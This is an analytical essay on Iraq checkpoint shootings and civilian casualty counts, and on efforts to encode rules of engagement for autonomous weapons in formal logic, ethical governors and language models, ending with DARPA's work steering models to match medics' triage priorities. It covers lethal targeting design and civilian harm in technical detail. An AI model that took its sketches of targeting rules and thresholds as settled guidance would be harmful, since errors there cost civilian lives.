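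Brigadier General Peter Vangjel, who led the US investigation, called the death "a tragic accident". The military's account, DVIDS's *Investigation Finds Italian Officer's Death a 'Tragic Accident'*, reports that he found no negligence by the soldiers. The extract in JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent [US DOD]* (2005) recommends no disciplinary action. It also cites earlier occasions when US units had coordinated successfully with outside organisations. The US and Italian governments disagreed about how much the Americans had known about this rescue.

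Human Rights Watch (2005) accepted that the investigation had cleared the soldiers but thought it showed that the Army had not applied the lessons of two years of running checkpoints. It seems better to focus on that failure. The simplest way to save Calipari would have been to send the soldiers home once the ambassador had passed, and no step in the sequence required anyone to check whether the roadblock was still needed.

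The case also shows how hard it is to say whether soldiers are "experienced". According to the text on Grillotalpa, the acting platoon sergeant was a New York City police officer in civilian life, and the gunner had served on two types of machine gun. But their immediate supervisors had been in Iraq for only a few weeks, this was their first full day of duty, and none of that experience included learning how people in Baghdad drive at night.

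### Who counted the dead

Civilian casualties at checkpoints and from convoys were high in the spring and summer of 2005. In new guidance that year, the US command in Iraq told soldiers to use the graded steps. In 2006 Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who commanded coalition ground forces there, ordered investigations of shootings that killed or seriously injured civilians. The published casualty figures do not all measure the same thing.

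| Period | Figure | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About one civilian killed a day | US command, from units' own reports |
| Mid-2006 | About one civilian killed a week | US command, from units' own reports |
| Year to mid-2007 | 429 civilians killed or wounded | US military statistics obtained by McClatchy Newspapers |
| 2004 to 2009 | About 680 civilians killed, including some 30 children, in nearly 14,000 incidents | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, from the leaked Iraq war logs |

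The new procedures probably account for some of the large fall from one death a day to one a week. But commanders had also begun asking about every death, and Iraqis were learning to keep away from American vehicles. No comparable group of soldiers continued under the old guidance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the procedures from that of the other changes. The 2007 figure is higher partly because it includes the wounded.

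All four figures come from reports by the unit that did the shooting. A convoy that fired at a car and drove on might never have learned whether anyone died, and soldiers had a reason to record a dead driver as a suspected insurgent. Journalists who analysed the war logs could count what the reports contained but could not correct them. Even in these reports, civilians made up about four-fifths of the deaths.

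At least 95% of the incidents in the logs ended without a recorded civilian death, but not all of these were successes. In many, soldiers fired a warning shot and the car turned away, but waving a flag might have been enough to turn the driver away.

### The steps and the rule

Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell, an Army lawyer who had been chief of operational law for the multinational force in Iraq, argued in *The Army Lawyer* in April 2008 that the checkpoint procedure was based on a misunderstanding of escalation of force, which the Army had designed for peacekeeping. In the standard example, an angry crowd throws rocks at a squad, the squad can see that it faces a threat, and the steps stop it from using more force than it needs. At Iraqi checkpoints, soldiers seldom knew whether they faced a threat, and they were shooting people who posed none.

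From 2005, therefore, soldiers used the same steps for a different purpose, to find out whether a driver was hostile. But their training still told them to begin the steps only after they had seen a hostile act or hostile intent. Taken literally, this was circular, because a soldier needed to wave a flag at a car to help him decide whether the driver meant to attack him, but could not wave it until he had decided that the driver did.

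Trainers tried to fix this by telling soldiers to start the steps when they "perceived" hostile intent, but soldiers then had to work out how perceived hostile intent differed from hostile intent. One training packet told soldiers to consider the steps if a driver ignored instructions but had not yet shown "overt" hostile intent, although giving instructions is itself one of the steps.

Bagwell also thought the word "escalation" led soldiers to treat the sequence as the rule. They might believe they had to try each step and fail before moving to the next, which is dangerous if a bomber is already close. For the same reason, a soldier who has shone the light, shouted and fired a warning shot may feel entitled to shoot to kill, even though he has learned only that the car is still moving.

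He proposed calling the procedure the Threat Assessment Process and reducing it to three parts:

1. Get the person's attention. A soldier can begin at the slightest suspicion, without having seen anything hostile.
2. Communicate what he has to do.
3. Decide whether he is a threat. His response is evidence, along with everything else the soldier can see.

The measures become options that soldiers may use in any order or all at once. If a soldier decides that the person is a threat, he ends the process and chooses force that suits the danger, without first trying something weaker. If the threat is obvious from the start, he doesn't need the process.

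This clearly improves on the circular version. Bagwell says that beginning the process never hurts anyone, which is true of flags and signs. But he also lists warning shots among the ways to communicate with cars near convoys, and a warning shot can kill someone further down the road or frighten a driver into accelerating. His third part also leaves the hard question to the soldier. He writes that the decision is "not based on completing rote steps in a process" and that an infinite number of factors shape it. The legal test is whether a reasonable soldier in similar circumstances would have seen a threat, so an engineer who programmed the first two parts would still need to find out what reasonable soldiers see as a threat.

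### What the checklist kept

The checklist kept three cues that experienced soldiers use: the car's distance, its approach speed, and its response to a warning. These are good choices because a private can learn them in an afternoon and they don't depend on a theory about body language. Soldiers can also prompt the third cue themselves by giving a warning, which makes it more useful than most of the cues taught on the profiling courses.

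But ignoring a warning is strong evidence only if harmless people rarely do it. Suppose that one driver in 10,000 is a bomber, that he ignores every warning, and that 1% of harmless drivers also fail to respond. For every bomber, soldiers will then meet about 100 harmless drivers who ignore a warning. If better signs and lights cut that 1% to 0.1%, they will meet about ten, even if the gunners are no more skilled.

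The checklist left out the reasons a driver might not respond to a warning. In January 2005 a car came towards an American foot patrol at dusk in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. The soldiers fired warning shots and then fired into the car. They killed the parents in the front and found their children in the back. The photographer Chris Hondros, who was with the patrol, published pictures of the children covered in blood. The steps covered only whether the car kept coming after a warning, but a driver who hears shots may well speed up to get his children away.

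Some of the cues missing from the checklist reappeared as advice. Chiarelli wanted soldiers to count the people in a car, because few if any suicide car bombers had carried a passenger. Bagwell treats children in a car as a good sign that it is harmless. He also considers the position of the driver's hands and whether the driver seems to be manoeuvring for an advantage. His list includes sweating and shifty eyes, which are much weaker evidence because a harmless driver may show both when a machine gun is pointed at him.

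Most of these cues are hard to use at the distance where they would help. At night, a gunner 100 metres away behind a spotlight may be unable to see into the car. Thermal imagers don't solve this problem, because window glass blocks the heat radiation they detect.

The diagram in the Afghan task force's version had a place for such cues between "show" and "shoot", where soldiers were to make a split-second observation and re-evaluate the threat, "looking for signs". It did not list any signs, so this step depended on knowledge of frightened drivers that an experienced sergeant might have but a new soldier would mostly lack.

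### Gains and costs of writing it down

Writing the steps down made soldiers more consistent. Without written steps, a driver's chance of surviving a mistake would have depended more on which unit he met and what that unit had been through in the past week. Shared procedures also let drivers learn what to expect, but only if neighbouring units used the same signals.

The steps were also easy to teach, which mattered because armies rotate their soldiers. An experienced sergeant goes home just when he has learned the road. His replacement can learn a list of distances and signals on the first day, but he can't yet tell which drivers are merely confused.

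The third gain was that shootings became easier to review. Investigators cannot inspect a gunner's judgment, but they can ask whether he used the light before he fired and how far away the car was. Commanders who collected such answers could see that drivers were missing a particular sign and move it. Review also teaches soldiers what investigators look for. A unit can follow every step correctly and still shoot a family, with a complete record of its compliance. Bagwell wanted soldiers to know that nobody would prosecute them for an honest mistake. That would do little for the family, but it might make soldiers' accounts franker.

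A machine could do some of this better than a gunner. It could measure a car's speed many times a second and work out whether the driver was braking hard enough to stop. In the earlier example, it would not fire on the man who was about to stop 3 metres past the line. Judging cars by their braking would be a better rule than the line itself, but programmers could formalize it only after someone had decided how far past the line the soldiers should let a car go.

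Enemies can learn rules too. In March 2007 a US general said that soldiers had let a car through a Baghdad checkpoint because there were two children in the back seat. The adults parked it, ran, and detonated it with the children inside. Removing children from the Army's list of reassuring signs would have made soldiers more likely to shoot families, but keeping them on it would have given bombers a reason to bring children. A sergeant could at least give the cue less weight for a few weeks after such an attack, whereas a machine would give it the same weight until somebody changed the program.

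## Writing rules of engagement as formal logic

A soldier can work from an incomplete checklist because he fills the gaps from his own knowledge of roads and drivers, but a program has only what somebody wrote down. Some engineers have therefore tried to write rules of engagement in a formal logic, which lets a program derive exactly what follows from them.

### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

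Formal versions of rules of engagement usually use deontic logic, the logic of duties. It adds three operators to ordinary logic: O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

Philosophers explain standard deontic logic by imagining ideal worlds, in which everyone does what they should. An action is obligatory if people do it in all of these worlds, and forbidden if they do it in none. So if one action necessarily involves another, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second. For example, a medic who must bandage a prisoner must also touch him. Likewise, a ban on the second action is also a ban on the first, so a rule against firing into a village also forbids firing at a sniper in the village.

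Ordinary logic causes trouble when rules have exceptions, as military rules usually do. Suppose one rule forbids firing at civilians and another permits firing at a civilian who is burying a bomb. The man burying the bomb is still a civilian, so both rules apply, and the program derives that firing at him is both forbidden and permitted. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the machine must shoot everyone. An engineer can avoid the contradiction by writing the exception into the first rule. But then the program has to establish that a man is not burying a bomb before it can derive that he is protected, and every new exception adds another condition to rule out.

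Plain deontic logic also fails on duties that arise only because someone has broken a rule, a kind of problem the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. A soldier must not shoot civilians, but if he shoots one, he must treat that person. He cannot treat a civilian he shot without having shot one, so the logic implies that he had a duty to shoot a civilian. In the ideal worlds nobody shoots civilians, so there is nobody to treat. Any real weapon will sometimes hit the wrong person, so it needs rules for what to do next.

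### Rules that other rules can defeat

Defeasible rules hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that combines them with deontic operators and covers duties to make up for a breach. Each rule has a label, some conditions and a conclusion, and a separate list records which rules defeat which others. To prove a conclusion, the program finds a supporting rule whose conditions are true. For every rule with the opposite conclusion, it must then show either that the rule does not apply or that a stronger rule defeats it.

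Here is a very small set of rules of engagement in this form:

- **r1:** hostile intent ⇒ P(engage)
- **r2:** civilian ⇒ F(engage)
- **r3:** direct participation in hostilities ⇒ P(engage), and r3 beats r2
- **r4:** surrender ⇒ F(engage), and r4 beats r1 and r3

An armed machine monitoring a road at night detects a man digging at the roadside. He may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch.

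| What the program has accepted as true | Rules that apply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about him yet | None | None |
| Civilian | r2 | Forbidden |
| Hostile intent | r1 | Permitted |
| Civilian, hostile intent | r1, r2 | None |
| Civilian, hostile intent, direct participation | r1, r2, r3 | Permitted |
| All of these, and surrender | r1, r2, r3, r4 | Forbidden |

The case in the fourth row could easily happen. The program might classify the man as a local farmer and not detect him putting anything in the hole, but still infer hostile intent because he looks up whenever a military vehicle passes. The rule on hostile intent permits firing and the rule on civilians forbids it. Neither rule overrides the other, so the program can't prove either conclusion.

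A programmer could settle the clash by ranking the two rules. US rules allow self-defence against anyone who shows hostile intent, so a programmer working for the US might rank r1 above r2. A European army that interprets "hostile intent" more narrowly might reverse the order.

The engineer could also make holding fire the default. If she adds a rule, weaker than all the others, that forbids firing at anyone, it settles the first row, where no other rule applies. It does not settle the clash between r1 and r2, because those two rules are still equally strong and the new one is too weak to defeat r1. To cover both cases, she has to put the default outside the logic, in the part of the program that controls the trigger, so that the machine fires only if it has proved that firing is permitted.

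In the fourth row, this has the same effect as ranking the protection of civilians above hostile intent. It settles a legal question on which armies differ, although it looks like a technical safeguard. It also carries a risk, since if the man is burying a bomb, the next convoy may drive over it.

None of these rules would make a machine hold fire when it is allowed to shoot. If scouting counts as direct participation, r3 would permit the machine to shoot the girl with the goats. An engineer could add a rule against firing at children and rank it above r3, but somebody would have to tell the engineer that the rule was needed and whether it still applied to a child about to throw a grenade.

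### Where the priorities come from

Lawyers and programmers often resolve conflicts between rules by preferring the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus argue in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) that preferring the more specific rule is misleading.

They use the example of someone who tells you that you must cook on Monday and that you must not cook vegetables that morning. These instructions don't conflict, even though the specific one seems to override the general one, because you can obey both by cooking something else. When instructions do conflict, their system gives priority to the later one. If the person first forbids you to cook vegetables and later says you must help cook them, helping becomes an exception to the ban. If the instructions come in the opposite order, the ban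 cancels the duty to help.

Letting later orders override earlier ones works well when they all come from one commander. If a captain forbids firing into a village and then permits firing at a mortar team there, the permission is an exception to the ban. If he bans all firing into the village an hour later, the exception lapses.

Under Olson and colleagues' rules, a later norm overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it, which would be dangerous for the laws of war. Suppose a machine starts with a ban on shooting people who have surrendered and later receives permission to shoot anyone digging by the road. If a man has been digging there and then surrenders, both norms apply to him, and the permission overrides the ban. An army would need to rank the law above any order, regardless of when the order came. Olson and colleagues' calculus records when someone stated a norm but not how much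 authority that person had, and they leave merging the norms of different people and institutions to future work.

They designed it to track one person's changing wishes, so this is not a flaw given their aim. They checked it by proving twelve theorems, which they illustrated with cooking examples, and were still implementing it in software.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who used the US Army's 2006 survey to argue for armed robots, built the best-known program of this kind with two colleagues at Georgia Tech. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It checks each proposal as follows:

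1. It converts sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "target is inside the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". The design attaches a level of certainty to each identification and compares it with a threshold chosen for the mission.
2. It retrieves the rules that are in force. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the mission sit in short-term memory.
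3. It checks every prohibition and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It checks whether any rule obliges the robot to attack, and blocks the attack if none does.
5. It searches for the least harmful way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries each release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated "carnage". If this is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and gives up when it runs out of weapons.
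6. If it has blocked the attack, the robot carries on with its mission, and the governor reports which rules were responsible.

Requiring an obligation in step 4 is stricter than the law and builds in some restraint, since permission alone is never enough for the robot to fire. But that restraint depends on whoever writes the obligations. One obligation the researchers used was to engage enemy convoys, which would have left the robot no basis for letting one pass if nobody else was in danger.

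The limit in step 5 comes from a table with five levels of military necessity. The governor allows no collateral damage at the lowest level, low damage at the second, and high damage at the highest. Arkin and colleagues describe the values as purely hypothetical. These values are also the part of the program that most needs an experienced commander's judgment.

They demonstrated the governor in a simulator with an unmanned aircraft that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the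 people in the taxi.

Both scenarios show that the program applied its rules as its designers intended. They are weak evidence of how well it would work in a war, because two scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate, and the project assumed that accurate identification of targets would eventually be possible. Arkin and colleagues later proposed to DARPA a scoring scheme that reuses the convoy scene. It would be a much better test, because it would generate many variations of the scene and score a weapon's behaviour in each.

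Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". This seems true of the cemetery, which somebody can mark on a map, but less true of the man by the road. Arkin also told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design, since researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects.

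### Proofs about missions

While the governor checks an attack at the last moment, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School and their industrial partners check the whole mission before the robot leaves. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a chart of goals, each with three possible outcomes. The robot may succeed, fail beyond recovery, or detect that continuing would break an ethical constraint. A robot watching for bombs on a road might go on to the next stretch if it succeeds, return to base if its camera breaks, and call a commander if the next step would be to fire at someone it cannot identify.

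The mission chart separates constraints from ordinary failures because the two often call for different next steps. The chart then goes into an ontology, a formal description of the vehicles, goals and constraints and how they relate. A reasoning program can use the ontology to prove that each vehicle is capable of carrying out its goals, that no path through the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one path might succeed.

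The ontology language that Brutzman and colleagues use treats missing facts as unknown, so the reasoner may fill a gap instead of reporting an error. For example, if a rule requires every strike to have a commander who approved it and the plan names none, the reasoner may infer that some unnamed commander approved it. It may also conclude that two things with different names are the same. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of problem and were looking for a fix.

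They test missions in simulation, and earlier versions of their control software have run underwater robots at sea. But their proofs assume that the robot can tell when it is about to break a constraint, which they acknowledge but do not report testing.

### Formulas for targeting law

Some legal tests require weighing things against each other, which true-or-false rules do badly. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, propose a design that gives each possible attack two scores, one for military advantage and one for the welfare of civilians, which falls as the expected harm rises. Since nobody knows exactly what an attack will do, the program takes an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

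expected score = Σ *p*(*r*) × *v*(*r*)

Here *p*(*r*) is the probability of a result and *v*(*r*) is its score. If an attack has an 80% chance of harming nobody (a score of 10) and a 20% chance of hitting a bus (a score of 0), its civilian score is 8. An attack certain to do minor damage might also score 8, though many commanders would not regard the two as equal.

The program then applies its legal tests to the scores. Translating the law into formulas can easily change its meaning. The law requires attackers choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least, but the formula compares targets only if their advantage is exactly equal. A target scoring 7.01 for advantage would therefore pass this test even if another scoring 7.00 would put far fewer people at risk.

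The formula for proportionality has a worse problem, because it reverses the legal rule that a greater military advantage can justify more harm. As printed, it permits an attack if the advantage is no greater than a fixed multiple of the civilian score. Suppose the multiple is 1 and two attacks would do equal harm, each with a civilian score of 5. The formula permits the attack with an advantage of 4 and forbids the one with an advantage of 6. This looks like a slip, because the formula for minimising harm multiplies the two scores and gives sensible results. Both faults are easy to fix, and the explicit rules make them much easier to find than they would be in a neural network.

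The design is hypothetical, though Zurek and colleagues refer to an earlier paper's experiments on some of the tests. They assume a function that removes unlawful targets, and admit that building it would require sophisticated recognition. They think the main difficulty is the scoring, not the reasoning. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but reasonable commanders could disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum or a hotel with people in it. Zurek and colleagues suggest either writing a formula for the scores or training a program on results that people have scored, and both methods would require commanders' judgment.

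### Language models as translators

Translating law into logic by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They had language models translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies handle complaints, and found the results promising when compared with experts' versions.

Their examples of mistakes would be alarming in rules of engagement. One translation listed when a company may close a complaint but left out the rule that it otherwise must not. The military equivalent would list when a machine may fire but contain no general ban on firing. Another translation turned a permission into an obligation, which would make a machine shoot whenever it was allowed to. That mistake came from an early prompt and did not recur with later ones.

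The main measure halves a passage's score when the translation omits something, so a translation that omits the general ban could still score 50%. The stricter measure, which counts only perfect translations, would suit weapons better. The models also gave different outputs on different runs, even with settings meant to prevent this, so lawyers would have to approve one translation and keep it fixed.

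*From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) uses a harder test. Models learn to map rules and their exceptions from Chinese provisions and are then tested on different material, including 266 English provisions from US tax law, European data protection law and company policies. Rules of engagement would be a further step away from all of these.

Engineers can also give a language model the rules in English instead of formal logic. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) does this with ten rules for a checkpoint, each marked "critical" or "high" priority. Under these rules, the system must have sensor evidence confirming hostile intent before it uses force, and it should only monitor if intent is ambiguous.

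Tests of whether language models apply military law give mixed results. In *WARBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, scored 92.0% for legal compliance across 136 scenarios. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31.0%, and a weapon that has lost radio contact might have to rely on a model of that size. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports "critical gaps", using questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. A prover with the right rules and facts would not make reasoning mistakes, but a language model might at least cope with a description its designers had not foreseen.

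### Open texture

All of these systems need someone or something to supply the facts. The prover can show that r4 overrides r1, but it cannot determine whether the man has surrendered. "Surrender", "civilian" and "hostile intent" are predicates, which are conditions that the program treats as true or false of a person.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 to describe how, for most words that describe the world, something may always turn up that nobody considered when they settled the definition. He distinguished this from vagueness, which people can reduce by sharpening a word's limits, for instance by deciding that "night" starts an hour after sunset. Open texture remains after they have done this. One of his examples was a creature that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, which our rules for using the word "cat" do not cover.

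The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought this was partly because lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and partly because they have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. Nobody has weighed children's pleasure against quiet in the park until someone asks about the toy car, so an official who decides the question is making a choice, not just discovering what the rule meant.

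Suppose the engineer defines "burying a bomb" as digging by a military route at night with an explosive device in or near the hole, so that the program has something to look for. Then a man digs up a bomb that someone else planted, because his children walk along that road. He fits the definition, but no sensible soldier would call him a participant in hostilities. The engineer can add an exception for people removing bombs, but then she has to define "removing", because a bomber may also take a device out to repair it. Each exception makes the rules more precise but adds a new word that someone must decide how to apply, much as the rule about landing gear kept needing exceptions.

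The checkpoint rules for the language model have the same problem. They require sensors to confirm hostile intent, but somebody has to decide which movements, at what distance, count as confirmation. That decision should draw on the cues elicited from soldiers and account for the soldiers' errors and disagreements about them.

Before a machine can apply these rules, it also has to recognise that a situation is ethically significant. In slides published by ASU College of Law (2013), the ethicist Wendell Wallach treated this and implementing norms as two separate hard problems. If the man by the road raises his arms with the shovel still in his hand, a machine that is not checking for signs of surrender will have nothing to prompt it to evaluate r4.

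### Three obstacles to following rules

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, argues that people don't notice how hard it is to follow the law because they are so good at it. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) describes three obstacles for a machine.

Heterogeneity means that laws differ greatly in kind. Some are nearly as precise as computer instructions, while others are almost as abstract as "treat people with respect". Some laws restrict actions and others permit them. A program can apply the boundary of a kill zone directly, but an instruction to respect civilians must first be broken into many narrower rules.

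Semantic variation means that a rule's effect may depend on a word whose meaning is hard to define. Schieman's example is a treaty provision that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. The rule could be very restrictive or restrict very little, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets.

Global reasoning means applying many rules together while considering their purposes and past cases. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire at unmarked vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Working out what to do requires knowing why each rule exists.

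Defeasible logic helps most with global reasoning, because it can record which rule takes precedence, provided someone foresaw the conflict. It does almost nothing to clarify what "reasonable" means. Schieman does not claim that any of these obstacles is permanent.

He also has some sympathy with the objection that a machine need only act as the law requires, without representing the law. But he worries that a machine trained on lawful examples would learn something that only resembles the ban on attacking civilians, and that nobody could confirm it had learned the right rule. This is a good argument for keeping at least the prohibitions explicit, though an explicit prohibition does not help when the program misclassifies a farmer as a fighter.

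### Coping with uncertain predicates

One reply is to set thresholds. The machine estimates the probability that the man is a bomber and treats the claim as true only above, say, 85%, so the engineer does not need a perfect definition of a bomber. This gives testers something to measure and lets commanders adjust the threshold. Thresholds can also limit harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines how language models choose targets in simulations, takes its limits on acceptable civilian harm from a US military measure called Non-combatant Casualty Value.

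But if a program turns each estimate into "true", it discards the remaining doubt. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to each of three claims: the man is burying a bomb, he has not surrendered, and nobody else is nearby. All three pass a threshold of 85%, but if their errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one is wrong. The program should keep the probabilities throughout the calculation and apply a threshold to the whole decision. Someone would still have to choose that threshold, as in the formula for the captain facing the F-4s.

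Prototypes and case-based reasoning avoid definitions. The engineer stores clear examples of men burying bombs and men clearing ditches, with the right response to each, and the program compares each new man with them. This is closer to how experts recognise a situation, and incidents from interviews could be stored almost as soldiers told them. It also copes better with open texture, because an odd case can resemble one example in some ways and another in others. But someone has to decide which resemblances matter. A plastic jug beside the hole suggests a bomber if it holds explosive and a farmer if it holds water. Brutzman and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee that such a program will retrieve any relevant principle, so the designers lose the proofs that made logic attractive.

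When a predicate is uncertain, a machine can also hold fire, watch for longer or call a person. This protects the farmer, and the cruiser crews in Klein's studies often did the same. But waiting is sometimes dangerous, and an enemy who learns that the machine waits will try to look ambiguous, for instance by carrying a hoe. The approach also works only if the program can detect when it is uncertain. *WARBENCH* found no connection between how often language models refused military questions and how lawful their answers were when they did answer. A commander who receives hundreds of uncertain cases a night may also start approving them without looking closely.

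The remaining reply is to give machines only narrow missions, in which the predicates are mostly physical. A system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship can rely on speed, height and course, without having to judge whether its target has surrendered. Zurek and colleagues expect programs to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but think that recognising direct participation in hostilities will be harder. Narrow missions are easier to test and leave fewer unforeseen cases. Mistakes are still possible, as when the *Vincennes* crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. Narrow missions also exclude most of the work that calls for a soldier's judgment, including the road at night. Even a mission against vehicles in an empty valley depends on someone having judged correctly that the valley is empty, and on nobody arriving later, for example to clear a ditch.

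## Fitting a machine to a person's choices in test scenarios

Software that weighs military advantage against civilian harm needs someone to assign numerical values to each, and reasonable commanders would assign different ones. DARPA's In the Moment program tries to get such values from people without asking for them directly. Researchers give a person written scenarios with no agreed answer, infer the person's priorities from their choices, and configure a machine to choose as that person would.

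The program mainly concerns treating the wounded rather than using force. Its first subject was combat triage, in which a medic with too little time and too few supplies decides whom to treat first. In DARPA's (2022) announcement, program manager Matt Turek explained that engineers normally test software against answers people agree on, but that these decisions have no such answers. The program therefore compares machines' choices with those of individual people. One of its teams claims that the method would also suit rules of engagement.

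DARPA (2023) named Parallax Advanced Research and the software company Kitware as the builders of the machines, and CACI International as the evaluator. Other contractors study how people decide.

### From choices to a score

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers name an attribute, a tendency that differs between people and affects their choices. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, took six from the psychological literature and from interviews with triage experts.
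2. They write scenarios that force a trade-off. In one shown in *ALIGN* (2025), the patient with the more serious injuries is a thief.
3. They score the person. A medic answers a series of these questions, called probes, and the researchers combine the scores of the options he picks.
4. They steer a language model towards his score.
5. They measure how closely the machine's choices match his.

The scores in step 3 depend on how researchers interpret each option. In Hu and colleagues' set of 62 scenarios, the researcher who wrote each scenario labelled its options as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A medic might leave the thief until last because he expects the man to die anyway, but his choice would count as a sign that he thinks thieves deserve less care.

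Hu and colleagues steered their models with a written description of the attribute. To reduce random variation, they asked each question five times with the description they wanted and five times with the opposite one, and counted each answer from the second set as a vote against the option chosen. With steering, the best model, Llama 2 13B, went from matching high targets 49% of the time to 83%, and low targets from 51% to 86%. Falcon 7B barely improved overall.

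According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the language model in later versions rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute instead of choosing one, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option rated nearest the target. Suppose treating the thief first rates 0.2 for favouring the deserving, and treating the other patient first rates 0.8. The machine would treat the thief first if its target were 0.4 and second if its target were 0.6.

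Using a person's average score as the machine's target can exaggerate that person's preference. A medic who puts the thief second in two-thirds of such cases gets an average score of 0.6, but a machine with that target puts the thief second every time. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) counts a choice as correct if it is the one nearest the target, so the machine would get a perfect score on that measure.

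Kitware (2025) used a measure that would catch this:

alignment = 1 − |average score of the machine's choices − target|

The machine would score 0.8 out of 1. On this measure, steered machines improved on unsteered ones by 31% on average. But machines that behave differently can have the same average. One that chose at random between options scoring 0 and 1 would match a target of 0.5 almost perfectly over many cases, and so would one that always chose a middle option.

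Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, therefore compare the whole spread of a person's scores, *P*, with the machine's, *Q*. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where *M* is the average of the two distributions:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*), with *D*(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*)

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This measure distinguishes the random machine from the moderate one, but it compares only how often the person and the machine make each kind of choice, not in which cases. If a medic favours comrades in three cases out of ten, a machine that favours them in three different cases can still score 0.

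### Four attributes

Slides by the program's evaluation team and its partners (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*) define four attributes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that would suggest a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treating the victim before the attacker |
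| Affiliation focus | How far he ranks them by their connection to his own unit | Treating a man from his platoon before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How far he puts his own safety first when triage is dangerous | Staying behind a wall until the shooting stops |
| Search or stay | How far he favours looking for more casualties over treating the ones he has | Leaving a bandaged patient to check the next building |

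Earlier studies in the program used other attributes. Cohn and colleagues began with willingness to deny care, quality of life and mission success, and an internal test used "sacred values". Researchers can measure a person on any of these, but they have not shown that any particular four account for most of the differences among medics.

### What the tests found

Cohn and colleagues ran the first proper test of whether people trust machines that share their priorities, and found no significant effect for either attribute they measured. The attributes were volume of life (saving as many people as possible) and quality of life (favouring patients likely to recover well). The researchers showed 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics the choices of anonymous decision-makers, and asked how much they trusted each one.

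They then simplified the scenarios and added a score for how badly hurt each patient was. This time alignment predicted trust for volume of life but not for quality of life. They rescored the same data, using a larger group's answers to work out what each choice revealed, and found that alignment predicted trust for both. The new scoring may well be better, but they developed it after seeing a disappointing result, so testing it on new participants would be fairer.

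McVay and colleagues report a test with four new attributes and 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Each participant answered the probes and then saw decisions by machines that matched the participant closely, matched poorly or had not been steered. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

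When participants had to choose between an aligned machine and the unsteered baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. But people can prefer one of two machines quite consistently without trusting either very much, and the forced choice did not let participants keep the decision themselves. The 85% figure is good evidence that people liked the effect of the steering, but not that a medic would let the machine make decisions about his patients.

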